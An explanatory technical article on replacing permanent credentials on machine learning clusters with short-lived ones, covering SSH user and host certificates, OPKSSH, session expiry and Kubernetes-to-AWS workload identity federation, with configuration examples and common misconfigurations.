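# Short-lived credentials and certificate-based access for machine learning clusters

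## What credentials does a machine learning cluster use, and what is wrong with permanent ones?

A machine learning cluster is a set of networked computers, most of them with graphics processors (GPUs), on which many researchers train and run models. People connect to it from their own laptops, and the programs they start on the cluster connect to data stores and web services. Each connection needs a credential, which is data that a person or program uses to prove its identity. Clusters have traditionally used static credentials, which are keys, passwords and tokens that stay valid until someone revokes or replaces them. A short-lived credential expires automatically after minutes or hours, at most about a day.

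Authentication is establishing who is making a request, and authorisation is deciding what that person or program may do. When a server accepts a researcher's key, it has authenticated her, and its file permissions then determine whether she may open a colleague's dataset. Anyone who steals her key can authenticate as her and do everything she is authorised to do.

An invented laboratory with 300 researchers will serve as an example. Its largest training job runs for 30 days in 512 containers, which are programs packaged with the software they need and isolated from other programs on the same machine. The job periodically saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, to cloud storage. Jobs of this length are not unusual. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes plans for training jobs lasting from days to months on a British national supercomputer with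 5,448 GPUs.

### Keys, signatures and signed statements

The simplest credential is a shared secret, such as a password or an API key (a long random string that a web service gives to a user's programs). The user sends the secret, and the service compares it with its own record.

A key pair is two linked numbers generated by software: a private key, which stays with its owner, and a public key, which anyone may have. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The owner's software combines the private key with a message to produce a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if a different private key produced the signature. The owner never has to send the private key to anyone. The University of Cambridge's *SSH certificates at Maths*, a guide for users of the mathematics departments'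 cluster, notes that a valid signature comes either from the owner or from someone who has stolen the owner's private key.

Signatures also let one party vouch for another. A certificate authority (CA) is a service that signs a statement linking a public key to a name. A machine that already has the CA's public key can check the signature on the statement and then accept a key it has never seen before. Web browsers do this whenever they open an HTTPS page.

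An identity provider does a similar job for logins. It checks who a person or program is and issues a signed statement of that identity that other services rely on. For example, a user of the Isambard-AI supercomputer goes from its web portal to her university's login page and signs in with her usual password and second factor. She then returns to the portal, which receives her name, institution and email address.

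A common format for such statements is the JSON Web Token. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define it as a line of text whose parts full stops separate. A signed token has three parts: a header that names the signature method, a set of fields called claims, and the signature. The claims that matter most for a cluster are these:

- The issuer (`iss`) is whoever made the token.
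- The subject (`sub`) is the person or program that the token describes.
- The audience (`aud`) is the intended recipient. A service that does not find itself in this field must reject the token, so a token meant for the storage service is no use at the payroll system.
- The expiry time (`exp`) is a count of seconds since the start of 1970. From that moment recipients must refuse the token, though they may allow a few minutes for clocks that disagree.

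For the invented laboratory's big job, the issuer might be the cluster, the subject the job, the audience the cloud provider and the expiry an hour away. Jones and colleagues give an example with the issuer `joe` and the expiry 1300819380, which is 18:43 UTC on 22 March 2011. They made all these fields optional, and if the issuer leaves out the expiry time, the token may be as permanent as a password. Anyone who gets hold of an ordinary signed token can read it, because the signature protects the text from alteration but does not hide it. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

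### One researcher's day

One of the 300 researchers logs in from her laptop over SSH, the protocol people and programs use to log in to remote Linux machines. She generated a key pair when she joined. The private key is a file in the `.ssh` folder on her laptop. An administrator added the public key to a file called `authorized_keys` in her account on the login node, the machine through which researchers enter the cluster. Her laptop uses the private key to sign data specific to the new connection, and the node checks the signature against the public key and lets her in. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015) point out in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that any user or process with the private key can log in to the account. She can encrypt the key file with a passphrase,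 but the server cannot detect whether she did.

From the login node, a user submits a job to the scheduler, the software that decides where and when jobs run. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, requires no further secret. It runs the job under the user's Linux account, so the job can read whatever is in the user's home directory. By default it also copies the user's environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit from the session that started them, into the job. On a cluster that uses Kubernetes, a scheduler from the cloud industry, the user's tools would instead present a token or certificate from `~/.kube/config`, a file in the user's home directory.

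The job is now a workload, a program that runs without a person at the keyboard, and it has to fetch its training data from a bucket, a named store of files at a cloud provider. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the permanent credential for this is an access key, made up of an ID and a secret. The AWS command-line tool keeps both in a plaintext file, `~/.aws/credentials`, though many people put them in the environment variables `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` instead. According to AWS's *Secure access keys*, the IDs of permanent keys begin with `AKIA` and those of temporary keys with `ASIA`.

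Google Cloud's service accounts serve the same purpose. Automated workflows use these accounts instead of people, and the accounts have no passwords. The permanent credential is a file containing a private key. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys*, a program signs a JSON Web Token with that key, exchanges it for an access token, and presents the access token to the storage service. The access token expires after 60 minutes by default, according to Google Cloud, but the key file stays valid until someone disables or deletes it. Token expiry therefore gives little protection if a thief copies the file, because the thief can keep requesting new tokens.

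While the job runs, it reports its progress to an experiment tracker, a web service that stores and plots the results of training runs. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, follow its guide *Track Experiments with Weights & Biases (WandB)* and run a login command once on the login node. They paste in an API key, which the command appends to `~/.netrc`. Later jobs read the key from that file, so researchers don't have to log in again until someone changes the key. The tracker's software also looks for the key in other places, starting with the environment variable `WANDB_API_KEY`, according to Weights & Biases' *wandb login*.

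In the evening she uploads a model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a login that has partly moved away from permanent tokens. By default, she approves the login in her browser, and her machine receives a token that expires but renews automatically as long as she keeps using it. She can still paste in a token from her settings page, and a script that logs in without a person has to use a token from that page. Either way, her machine stores the token in `~/.cache/huggingface/token`.

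| Step | Usual credential | Where it lies | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Private SSH key | A file in `~/.ssh` | Someone deletes the matching public key from every server |
| Login node | Public SSH key | A line in `authorized_keys` | Someone deletes the line |
| Scheduler | Her Linux account (Slurm); a token or certificate (Kubernetes) | `~/.kube/config` for Kubernetes | Someone closes the account; varies for Kubernetes |
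| Storage bucket | AWS access key, or Google service account key | `~/.aws/credentials`, a key file, or environment variables | Someone revokes, disables or deletes the key |
| Experiment tracker | API key | `~/.netrc` or `WANDB_API_KEY` | Someone replaces the key |
| Model hub | Access token | `~/.cache/huggingface/token` or `HF_TOKEN` | Someone revokes it; browser-login tokens lapse if she stops using them |

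### Copied, shared and forgotten

Almost everything in the last column depends on a person remembering to act. If each of the 300 researchers has one SSH key, one cloud key, one tracker key and one hub token, the laboratory has 1,200 secrets to keep track of, not counting robot accounts or second copies.

Second copies of a credential are easy to make. A single Hugging Face login with a pasted token can write the token to two files and to the password store of Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. When someone creates a service account key in Google's web console, the browser usually saves it in the downloads folder. If a colleague creates the key for them, Google Cloud warns that more copies may remain in mailboxes and chat histories. People also leave keys in source code, and a private repository may later become public without anyone checking it first. Mila's sample training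 script sends some of the job's environment variables to the tracker as a record of the run, using a filter that passes only names beginning with `SLURM`. A researcher who removed that filter would upload her `WANDB_API_KEY`, and any cloud keys in the job's environment variables, to a page that her whole team can read.

A copied key is often more useful to an attacker than a password, because many services require a second proof of identity only when someone signs in with a password. Google Cloud makes this point about service accounts, which have no extra sign-in checks. Ylonen and colleagues found a related weakness in SSH keys for automated work, which people usually store unencrypted because nobody is present to type the passphrase when a script runs.

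Organisations also lose track of permanent keys. A 2015 guide by Ylonen and colleagues reported that many organisations did not know how many SSH keys gave access to their systems or who had copies, and that some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of keys for automated access alone. An unapproved line in an `authorized_keys` file could go unnoticed for years. The guide is more than a decade old, and two of its four authors worked for companies in the key-management business, but the University of Cambridge raises much the same concern today when it asks its mathematicians whether some entries were copied "temporarily" from another cluster and then forgotten.

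The problem gets worse when people leave. Suppose the researcher leaves and the laboratory closes her account with its identity provider. The copy of her public key in a shared project account on the login node still works, and so does the service account key she once saved on her home computer. Ylonen and colleagues recommend searching server logs for keys that nobody uses, and expect many of them to belong to people who have left.

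Static keys also make it hard to tell who did what. Five researchers who share one access key appear in the log as one user. AWS advises using a separate key for each application, partly so that the applications can be told apart in its logs. Hugging Face abolished organisation-wide tokens after an intrusion in 2024 to improve traceability, TechTarget reported. A stolen key makes the problem harder, because the thief's requests appear under the victim's name. Expiry does not solve this, and Google Cloud says that a thief can use one of its 60-minute access tokens to impersonate the owner until it expires.

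A stolen key often gives access to other credentials. A thief with an SSH key for a cloud machine can log in and request the token for the machine's service account from its metadata server, an internal service that supplies programs with credentials. Ylonen and colleagues thought SSH keys linked servers so densely in many organisations that an attacker who entered a few could probably spread to most of the rest. AWS says exposed long-term credentials are the top entry point in the incidents its response team sees.

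A laboratory can reduce these risks without giving up permanent keys. An administrator can restrict a key's line in `authorized_keys` to one network address and one command, so that a stolen copy doesn't work from anywhere else. Ylonen and colleagues recommended public keys for automated access largely because they allow such restrictions. Replacing keys regularly also helps. But someone has to restrict and replace every key, and Ylonen and colleagues knew of organisations that spent person-years annually setting up access by hand.

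Permanent keys also have an advantage, since they don't expire halfway through a job. Despite its warnings, Google Cloud advises against setting expiry dates on service account keys in production systems, because an expired key can cause an outage. Such an outage is a serious worry for a job that runs for 30 days. Google Cloud prefers other methods of authentication, and regular replacement where a key is unavoidable.

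### When the key can read model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a file of them is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who copies the final checkpoint can run the model elsewhere, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, without paying for the 30 days of computing that produced it. Google Cloud advises treating a key as if it were as valuable as the resources it gives access to. By that standard, a key in a researcher's home directory that gives access to the weights of the laboratory's best model needs the same protection as the model itself.

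The training job has to read checkpoints as well as write them, because it resumes from the latest one after a crash. Its storage credential is therefore enough to download the weights. If all 512 containers hold the same static key, an intruder who gets into any one of them has it. The key also keeps working after the job ends on day 30, when nobody has a reason to look at its traffic.

Researchers' own tokens can give access to just as much. A Hugging Face token of the "read" type covers every repository its owner can read, including private ones, although Hugging Face's *User access tokens* also describes a fine-grained type that the owner can limit to particular models. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can download with a stolen token, but the thief can keep downloading until the token expires or someone revokes it. Revoking it does not recover weights the thief has already copied.

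## How does an SSH certificate replace a permanent SSH key?

An SSH certificate is a signed statement that the holder of a particular public key may log in under a given name until a given time. The researcher in the invented laboratory still keeps a key pair on her laptop and signs each connection with the private key. But the login node now checks that the laboratory's CA signed her certificate and that the certificate hasn't expired, instead of looking for her public key in `authorized_keys`. An administrator installs the CA's public key on the node, and that one key covers all 300 researchers. Nobody has to remember to remove people who leave, because a person who can't get a new certificate loses access when the old one expires.

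OpenSSH, the free software that provides SSH on most Linux machines, has supported certificates since 2010. Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, announced the format that March in *OpenSSH certified keys* (2010), a message in the IETF-SSH archive. HTTPS already used a certificate format called X.509, but Miller wrote that the developers were uncomfortable with its complexity. They wanted to add as little as possible that a stranger could attack before logging in. Under OpenSSH's published specification, a certificate contains a key, some facts about its holder and some conditions of use, all signed by another key that the server trusts.

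In 2016 Facebook publicly described its own system, in which the names in a certificate can stand for groups of servers. That same year, Netflix released the code of BLESS, a CA that runs as a small program on Amazon's cloud. Other SSH software was slow to support certificates. PuTTY, a popular Windows client, did not add support until 2022, according to *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026). That document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and Miller had offered to write one in 2010.

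### What the certificate contains

Suppose the researcher's account name is `anna` and she gets a 12-hour certificate at nine on a Monday morning. It has these fields, in the order of Miller's draft:

| Field | Purpose | Anna's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Key type | Names the kind of key | Ed25519, a common modern type |
| Nonce | Random bytes that stop an attacker from preparing two certificates that share a signature | 32 bytes |
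| Public key | The key that the CA vouches for | The one from her laptop |
| Serial number | A short reference for the CA's records, or zero | 4127 |
| Role | 1 for a user, 2 for a host (a server) | 1 |
| Identifier | Free text for the server's logs | `anna@lab.example` |
| Principals | The names the holder may use | `anna` |
| Valid after | Start of validity | 09:00 UTC, 7 December 2026 |
| Valid before | End of validity | 21:00 UTC, 7 December 2026 |
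| Critical options | Restrictions | Connections from the laboratory's network only |
| Extensions | Permissions | Terminal, port forwarding and some others |
| Reserved | Space for future use | Empty |
| Signature key | The CA's public key | The laboratory's |
| Signature | The CA's signature over everything above | 64 bytes and a label |

Like a JSON Web Token, the certificate stores its times as counts of seconds, here 1796634000 and 1796677200. OpenSSH gives the rule for accepting it as:

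valid after ≤ current time < valid before

The server starts refusing the certificate at exactly 21:00. The format also allows much longer lifetimes. A CA can make a certificate that never expires by setting every bit of the "valid before" field to one. The annotated example certificate in Miller's draft is valid from February 2011 to August 2039. At the University of Cambridge, mathematicians currently get certificates that last a month, which the university plans to cut gradually to a week at most. Such certificates are an improvement on a key that lasts forever, but they still last much longer than the 12-hour certificate that expires at 21:00.

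Critical options in an SSH certificate restrict what the holder can do, and extensions grant permissions. A server must refuse a certificate with a critical option it doesn't recognise, but it ignores an extension it doesn't recognise, so older software gives less access rather than more. With the critical option `verify-required`, the user must enter a PIN or give a fingerprint to a hardware key at each login. A server too old to recognise this option rejects the certificate instead of letting the user in without that check.

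The `source-address` option lists the network addresses from which the certificate works. The `force-command` option runs one fixed command whatever the user asks for, which suits an automated account that copies a dataset every night. An administrator has to write such restrictions line by line in `authorized_keys`, but the CA can put them into every certificate it signs.

Five of the six standard extensions enable a terminal, port forwarding, agent forwarding, graphical windows from the remote machine, and a start-up script in the user's home directory. The sixth relaxes a rule about touching hardware keys. Port forwarding carries other traffic through the SSH connection, so researchers can use it to open a notebook running on the cluster in a browser on their laptops. Agent forwarding lets the remote machine send signing requests back to the laptop, so Anna can connect from the login node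 to a second machine without copying her private key to the login node. An intruder who controlled the login node could send such requests too, so her CA leaves that permission out. This gives limited protection. OpenSSH's *sshd_config*, the manual for the server's settings, warns that disabling forwarding does not improve security while users can still run commands, because they can install their own forwarding software.

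The CA's signature covers every other field, so Anna cannot extend her certificate or add a colleague's name to it. She also cannot use it to sign certificates for other people, because SSH has no chains of authorities like those on the web, where one CA certifies another. A server therefore needs the public key of each CA whose certificates it accepts.

### From key pair to login

Anna makes her key pair on the laptop:

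```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519 -f ~/.ssh/cluster
```

She then starts the laboratory's certificate tool, which opens a browser window. She signs in to the identity provider with her password and a second factor, and the identity provider sends the CA a signed statement of who she is. The tool sends the CA her public key. The private key stays on the laptop. A CA that used OpenSSH's own signing program would now run something like this:

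```
ssh-keygen -s user_ca -I anna@lab.example -z 4127 -n anna -V +12h \
  -O source-address=192.0.2.0/24 -O no-agent-forwarding cluster.pub
```

Here `-s` points to the CA's private key, `-I` sets the identifier, `-z` the serial number, `-n` the principals and `-V` the lifetime. The CA has to take the name after `-n` from the identity provider's statement, because if it took it from Anna's request, she could ask for a certificate in a colleague's name.

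The result is a file, `cluster-cert.pub`, which she keeps next to the private key so that her SSH program can find it by name. CSC's *Setting up SSH keys*, a guide from Finland's supercomputing centre, describes two ways to get a certificate, which lasts 24 hours at CSC. Users can log in to a web portal, press a button next to their public key and download the certificate. Or they can run a helper program that displays a login link, asks for a six-digit code from the browser, and saves the certificate in the right place. Anyone can read a certificate's fields, including its expiry time, with `ssh-keygen -L`.

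Anna now connects with an ordinary command:

```
ssh -i ~/.ssh/cluster anna@login.lab.example
```

Her laptop sends the certificate in the place where it would have sent the bare public key, along with a signature that it makes with the private key for this connection. The login node lets her in if it can confirm all of the following:

1. The CA is one that the node trusts, and the CA's signature fits the contents of the certificate.
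2. The certificate's role is "user".
3. The node's own clock is within the validity period.
4. One of the principals may use the account `anna`.
5. The node understands every critical option, and the connection comes from an address on the list.
6. The signature from the laptop fits the public key in the certificate.

The last check means that a certificate is not a bearer token. A thief who copies only `cluster-cert.pub` cannot produce the signature needed to log in. This protection is weaker if the private key stays the same for years while the certificates change. Someone who copied Anna's private key last spring needs only today's certificate to use it, and SSH software does not treat certificates as secrets. A tool that makes a new key pair for each certificate avoids this problem.

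The laboratory can also require multi-factor authentication (MFA) by having the CA refuse to sign Anna's certificate until she has given a second factor. She does this once in the morning and can then connect as often as she likes until nine in the evening.

The login node does not contact the CA or the identity provider during these checks, so everyone who already has a certificate can keep working if the identity provider breaks down. For the same reason, if the laboratory dismisses Anna at noon, her certificate still works until 21:00 unless an administrator adds it to a revocation list.

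### Two server settings, and the keys they leave behind

Two settings in the login node's configuration can take the place of the `authorized_keys` files of 300 researchers:

```
TrustedUserCAKeys /etc/ssh/user_ca.pub

Match User vision
    AuthorizedPrincipalsFile /etc/ssh/vision_principals
```

The `TrustedUserCAKeys` setting specifies the file that contains the CA's public key. The laboratory needs nothing more for personal accounts, because by default a certificate must list the name of the account its holder wants to use, so Anna's certificate only lets her log in as `anna`.

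The `AuthorizedPrincipalsFile` setting handles shared accounts, such as one named `vision` for a project on image models. The file lists who may use the account, one name to a line:

```
anna
ben
```

*SSH certificates* (Candler, 2020) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Peter Moody suggested this arrangement for a web server's account. OpenSSH has supported this indirect matching of names to accounts since version 5.6, according to Linux Magazine's *OpenSSH 5.6 Released into the Wild*. Anna and Ben use their ordinary certificates, and the identifiers in those certificates show in the log which of them logged in. When Ben leaves, somebody should delete his name from the file. If nobody does, he still loses access within 12 hours, because the CA will not sign a new certificate for him.

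But neither setting turns off the old keys. OpenSSH still accepts every key in every `authorized_keys` file, so a laboratory that stops here has only added a second way to log in. A thief with a copy of Anna's old key can log in without going through the CA or the second factor, and the key doesn't expire.

The simplest remedy is one more line:

```
AuthorizedKeysFile none
```

The server then ignores those files. asymptosis (2021), in *AuthenticationMethods for ssh certificate*, confirms that this works and also endorses leaving the files in use but accepting only certificates as a type of key. With that alternative, however, a user can still mark a key in `authorized_keys` as a certificate authority for that account, according to OpenBSD's *sshd*, the manual for the OpenSSH server. Anna, or an intruder with five minutes in her account, could therefore add a private CA there and sign a certificate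 that never expires. Setting `AuthorizedKeysFile` to `none` prevents this too.

Administrators also have to check the `AuthorizedKeysCommand` setting and password logins. `AuthorizedKeysCommand` runs a program that looks up acceptable keys, often in a central directory, and old keys there are as much of a problem as old keys in a folder. OpenSSH also accepts passwords by default. Automated accounts are likely to need temporary exceptions, because nobody is there to sign in for them. The configuration that asymptosis posted shows that one server can use certificates for one account and ordinary keys for the rest.

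A laboratory could also make ordinary keys expire by adding an `expiry-time` to each line of `authorized_keys`, after which the server refuses that key. But someone would have to write a new date into 300 files every day to match what the CA does, and a user who can edit her own file can remove the date.

### Checking that the server is genuine

Anna also needs to check that she has reached the right server. Every SSH server has its own key pair, the host key, and proves its identity by signing with it. The first time Anna connects to a server, her laptop has no saved copy of its public key, so by default her SSH program shows her a fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, and asks whether to continue. If she says yes, the program saves the key in a file called `known_hosts` and checks the server's key against it on every later connection.

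This is known as trust on first use. It protects her from an impostor on later visits, but on the first visit she can't check the fingerprint unless someone has given it to her separately, and most people type "yes" without checking. An impostor cannot pass her login on to the real server, because her signature is valid for only one connection. But it can read any code she uploads and trick her into revealing other secrets. Linux Magazine describes phishing by servers that silently accept a login and then display a false password prompt.

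A host certificate removes the guesswork. The laboratory signs each server's host key with a CA, which can be separate from the one for users. *OpenSSH certificates* (2011), an early guide to the feature, sets this up in four steps. The administrator first creates the CA's own key pair with `ssh-keygen -f host_ca`. The second step is to sign the server's host key, with `-h` to mark the certificate as one for a host:

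```
ssh-keygen -s host_ca -I login -h -n login.lab.example -V +52w \
  ssh_host_ed25519_key.pub
```

A `HostCertificate` line in the server's configuration then tells the server to present the certificate. Finally, each researcher's `known_hosts` file gets a line with the CA's public key, shortened here:

```
@cert-authority *.lab.example ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3Nza...
```

Anna's laptop now accepts any machine in the laboratory's domain that presents a valid certificate for the name she typed. If the laboratory's 300 researchers log in to 20 machines, this removes up to 6,000 fingerprint prompts. When an administrator reinstalls a machine and gives it a new host key, the CA signs the new key and nobody sees a warning. People who see many false warnings learn to ignore them, so preventing them is probably as valuable as the protection on the first visit.

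Anna still has to get the CA's public key. The University of Cambridge publishes its key on a web page and suggests comparing it with the copy on a computer that the university manages. She also has to be careful if a server presents no certificate, or one that her SSH program cannot verify. Miller's draft allows the program to treat the key inside an unverified certificate as an ordinary key, so it may still ask her to confirm the fingerprint. If she types "yes" without checking, she could connect to an impostor. Setting `StrictHostKeyChecking yes` on her laptop makes her SSH program refuse unknown machines without asking.

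Host certificates usually last much longer than user certificates. The host certificate in GSI's *OpenSSH*, a guide from a German physics laboratory, was valid for a year from January 2020. The long lifetime matters less because the host key stays on one machine and does not let anyone log in.

Laboratories with older certificates may have trouble if the principals field is empty. An empty field originally made the certificate valid for any name, so a CA that left it empty by mistake could have issued a certificate that worked for every user who trusted that CA through `authorized_keys`. Miller (2025), in *anyone using certificates with an empty principals section*, called this behavior a "footgun", a feature with which people easily hurt themselves, and proposed removing it. According to the version 10.3 release notes (OpenSSH, 2026), an empty field now matches nobody, and servers using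 `TrustedUserCAKeys` never had the problem.

The change also affected host certificates. A server operator whom Heissler (2026) quotes in the same mailing-list thread found in August that new clients reject host certificates with an empty field, while older clients reject those that use an asterisk instead. A laboratory can avoid both problems by writing each server's full name in the field.

### What happens to an open session at 21:00

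An open SSH connection normally continues after the certificate expires, because the server checks the validity period only when Anna logs in. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, relies on this in a product that issues certificates valid for only two minutes. Rhea and Johnson's *Public keys are not enough for SSH security* explains that the connection can last longer than that once it has started. The certificate's lifetime therefore limits when someone can start a connection, and one that Anna opens at 20:59, just before her certificate expires, may last for days.

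An open connection can also carry new sessions, up to ten at a time by default in OpenSSH. Anna can open another terminal over a connection from the morning without presenting a certificate, and so can anyone who has taken over her laptop. An administrator can prevent this by setting `MaxSessions` to 1, but this inconveniences people who use the feature to avoid repeated logins.

Administrators have to configure the server separately to end sessions. The nearest built-in setting is `ChannelTimeout`, which closes sessions after a period of inactivity (five minutes with `session=5m`). But a thief who keeps typing, or a script that prints a line every minute, will never trigger it. OpenSSH also warns that programs from a closed session may continue to run, and that closing a session does not necessarily close the connection, so the client can ask for another session. `UnusedConnectionTimeout`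 closes connections that have no sessions left. Administrators who apply `ChannelTimeout` only to certain users should check their version, because OpenSSH (2026) fixed a bug in release 10.5, in August, that had made servers ignore the setting when it was applied that way.

The laboratory could enforce a firm limit on session length with a separate program that has administrator rights. The program would record the certificate's expiry time at login, then close the connection and stop the user's remaining processes at that time. Alternatively, the laboratory could send all SSH traffic through a gateway that cuts connections after a fixed number of hours. Either method would interrupt people's work, including file copies left running overnight. Jobs that Anna has already submitted to Slurm would continue, because they do not need her certificate or an open connection.

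### OPKSSH, which works without a separate CA

OPKSSH, free software that Cloudflare published in 2025, puts the identity provider's signed token into the SSH login, so the laboratory does not have to run a CA for its users.

Anna's laptop makes a key pair and opens a browser window, as before. This time the login request to the identity provider includes a number computed from her public key. Identity providers routinely copy a number from the request into the token they sign, to protect against replayed tokens. Anna's token therefore links her email address to her public key, even though the identity provider has no SSH-specific features.

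Heilman (2026), who works on OPKSSH, describes the next steps in *anyone using certificates with an empty principals section*. The software places the token inside an SSH certificate, mostly because SSH programs can already send one. When Anna connects, the server passes the certificate to an OPKSSH program through `AuthorizedKeysCommand`. The program verifies the token and checks whether the laboratory's policy allows this identity to use the account she requested. If both checks pass, the server accepts the certificate.

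With a CA, Anna's access is mainly decided in the morning, when the CA writes names into her certificate. With OPKSSH, the server checks its policy at each login, so an administrator who removes her from the policy at noon blocks her new connections from then on. A server that trusts a CA can do much the same with an `AuthorizedPrincipalsFile`, for the accounts that file covers.

*SSH logins in practice* (Birngruber, 2026) compared SSH certificates with OPKSSH for a research campus where hundreds of people reach a compute cluster, many from computers the campus does not manage. Both gave short-lived access after a browser login and required users to install a tool besides their SSH program. Birngruber listed host verification and control over forwarding as advantages of certificates, and the work of setting up a CA as a disadvantage. OPKSSH had more flexible policies and could use several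 existing identity providers at once, but it did not verify hosts.

Security is another argument for OPKSSH. Anyone who steals a CA's signing key can make certificates that every server will accept. A laboratory with a CA has to trust both the CA and the identity provider behind it, and an attacker who controls either can log in as anyone. With OPKSSH, the laboratory has to trust only the identity provider.

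However, OPKSSH adds software to every server, in the part of the system that decides who gets in. Each server also needs a network connection to fetch the identity provider's public keys, which machines deep inside a cluster may not have. OPKSSH also depends on details of OpenSSH that can change. For example, it used certificates with an empty principals field, because it does not know in advance which account a user will ask for, and these stopped working in OpenSSH 10.3. Heilman raised the problem on the mailing list and, about a day later, found that writing a dummy name into the field worked around it. Servers with an ordinary CA and `TrustedUserCAKeys` needed no change.

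For a small group with five servers and university accounts, OPKSSH is probably the easier choice, because the group doesn't have to run and guard a CA just to serve a few people. The case for OPKSSH is weaker on a large cluster, which needs host certificates and therefore some kind of CA. Its administrators may also want to control forwarding. A laboratory could also combine the designs, using OPKSSH for daily logins and a CA for host certificates. The host CA may sign only when a machine is new or its yearly certificate is due, so its key could stay offline for the rest of the year.

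## How does a training job reach cloud storage without a stored key?

Anna gets her SSH certificate by signing in through a browser each morning, but a training job that runs unattended for 30 days can't do that. The cluster can identify the job instead, because it started the job and has a record of which account it runs under. In workload identity federation, a cloud provider accepts the cluster's signed statement of what a job is and returns a short-lived credential, so the cluster doesn't need to store a key to the bucket.

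The signed statements are JSON Web Tokens. Most systems issue them under OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that also defines how an identity provider publishes the public keys for checking its tokens. Here, the cluster is the identity provider.

### The exchange, step by step

Suppose the invented laboratory runs its big job on Kubernetes and keeps the checkpoints in an AWS bucket. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same machine. This job has 512 pods with one container each. The pods belong to a namespace (a named section of the cluster) called `vision` and run under a robot account called `trainer`. Kubernetes and Google Cloud both call these accounts service accounts, but a Kubernetes service account exists only inside its cluster.

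The job's configuration requests a token with a particular audience and lifetime:

```
serviceAccountToken:
  audience: sts.amazonaws.com
  expirationSeconds: 3600
  path: token
```

The audience is AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. When a pod starts at 09:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, it finds a signed token in a file. The decoded contents look like this, in the layout that Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* gives, with some identifiers left out:

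```
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.lab.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:vision:trainer",
  "aud": ["sts.amazonaws.com"],
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "vision",
    "node": { "name": "gpu-031" },
    "pod": { "name": "pretrain-217" },
    "serviceaccount": { "name": "trainer" }
  }
}
```

The `iat` field gives the time of issue, and the token expires an hour later, at 10:00. The exchange then goes as follows:

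1. The AWS software in the container reads the token and sends it to the Security Token Service, along with the name of a role, which is a set of permissions at AWS. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the request needs no AWS credential.
2. The service reads the issuer's address in the token and finds it among the identity providers that the laboratory has registered.
3. The service gets the issuer's public keys. A document at a standard address, `/.well-known/openid-configuration`, says where to find them.
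4. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, and compares the audience and subject with the role's trust rule.
5. If everything fits, the service returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, which work for one hour by default.
6. The job uses these to sign its requests to the bucket.

The trust rule is a short piece of text that an administrator writes once. This is its core:

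```
"Principal": { "Federated":
  "arn:aws:iam::210987654321:oidc-provider/cluster.lab.example" },
"Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
"Condition": { "StringEquals": {
  "cluster.lab.example:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "cluster.lab.example:sub": "system:serviceaccount:vision:trainer" } }
```

The rule allows a token to use the role if it comes from this cluster, is meant for AWS, and describes the `trainer` account in `vision`. The rule does not check the pod's name, so all 512 pods can use the role, as can any other pod that runs under `trainer`. A separate policy lists what the role may do. If that policy allows access to every bucket the laboratory owns, a precise trust rule will not protect the buckets that the job does not need.

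If the job also uses other services, the pod can hold a separate token for each, with its own audience.

Some clusters have no connection to the public internet, so a cloud provider cannot fetch their public keys. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with Kubernetes* describes how an administrator can download the keys from the cluster and upload them by hand. Sidero Labs, which makes an operating system for Kubernetes machines, instead describes putting the two public files in a storage bucket that anyone can read. In both cases, somebody has to replace the copy when the cluster changes its signing key.

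Kubernetes ties each of these tokens to its pod, and the cluster refuses a token about a minute after its pod is deleted. An outside service that only checks the signature against public keys cannot tell that the pod is gone and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, will accept the token until it expires. If an administrator deletes `pretrain-217` at 09:10, anyone with a copy of its token can still obtain AWS credentials until 10:00, and those credentials last for another hour.

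### How a broad rule admits the wrong job

The subject line of the trust rule does most of the work, and it is easy to loosen. AWS's *Assign IAM roles to Kubernetes service accounts* explains how to admit every service account in a namespace: replace `StringEquals` with `StringLike` and the account's name with an asterisk. In the laboratory, the line would become:

```
"cluster.lab.example:sub": "system:serviceaccount:vision:*"
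```

This might be a reasonable shortcut when somebody writes it. But if a student sets up a demonstration website in `vision` months later, under an account called `demo`, the website can read and overwrite the checkpoints, although nobody decided that it should. An intruder who breaks into the website can then get the model weights with one request.

Ready-made configuration code can produce an even broader rule when the administrator leaves a setting blank. Cloud Posse's *Module* describes a component for creating AWS roles that treats an empty account name as all service accounts and an empty namespace as all namespaces. Gruntwork's *EKS IAM Role Assume Role Policy for Kubernetes Service Accounts* warns that another component does the same if both of its settings are null. Such code would be safer if it stopped with an error instead.

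The damage is greatest when many organisations share an issuer. GitHub Actions, which runs automated workflows for code repositories, uses one issuer address for all its public users. A rule that trusts that issuer and checks only the audience would let in a stranger's workflow, because the stranger can request a token with any audience.

Google Cloud has a less obvious version of the problem, which it calls identity sameness. Its Kubernetes service, GKE, identifies a job by the Google Cloud project, the namespace and the service account, but not by the cluster. *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes an untrusted team that adds a third cluster to a project, creates a namespace and an account with the same names as existing ones, and gets the same access. In the laboratory, a student who administers a test cluster could create `vision` and `trainer` there and read the real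 checkpoints. *Reduce identity sameness risks in multi-tenant fleets* explains that the problem extends across projects when an organisation groups its clusters into a fleet. Google Cloud's remedies are to put clusters in separate projects, use distinct namespace names, or add a condition that names the cluster.

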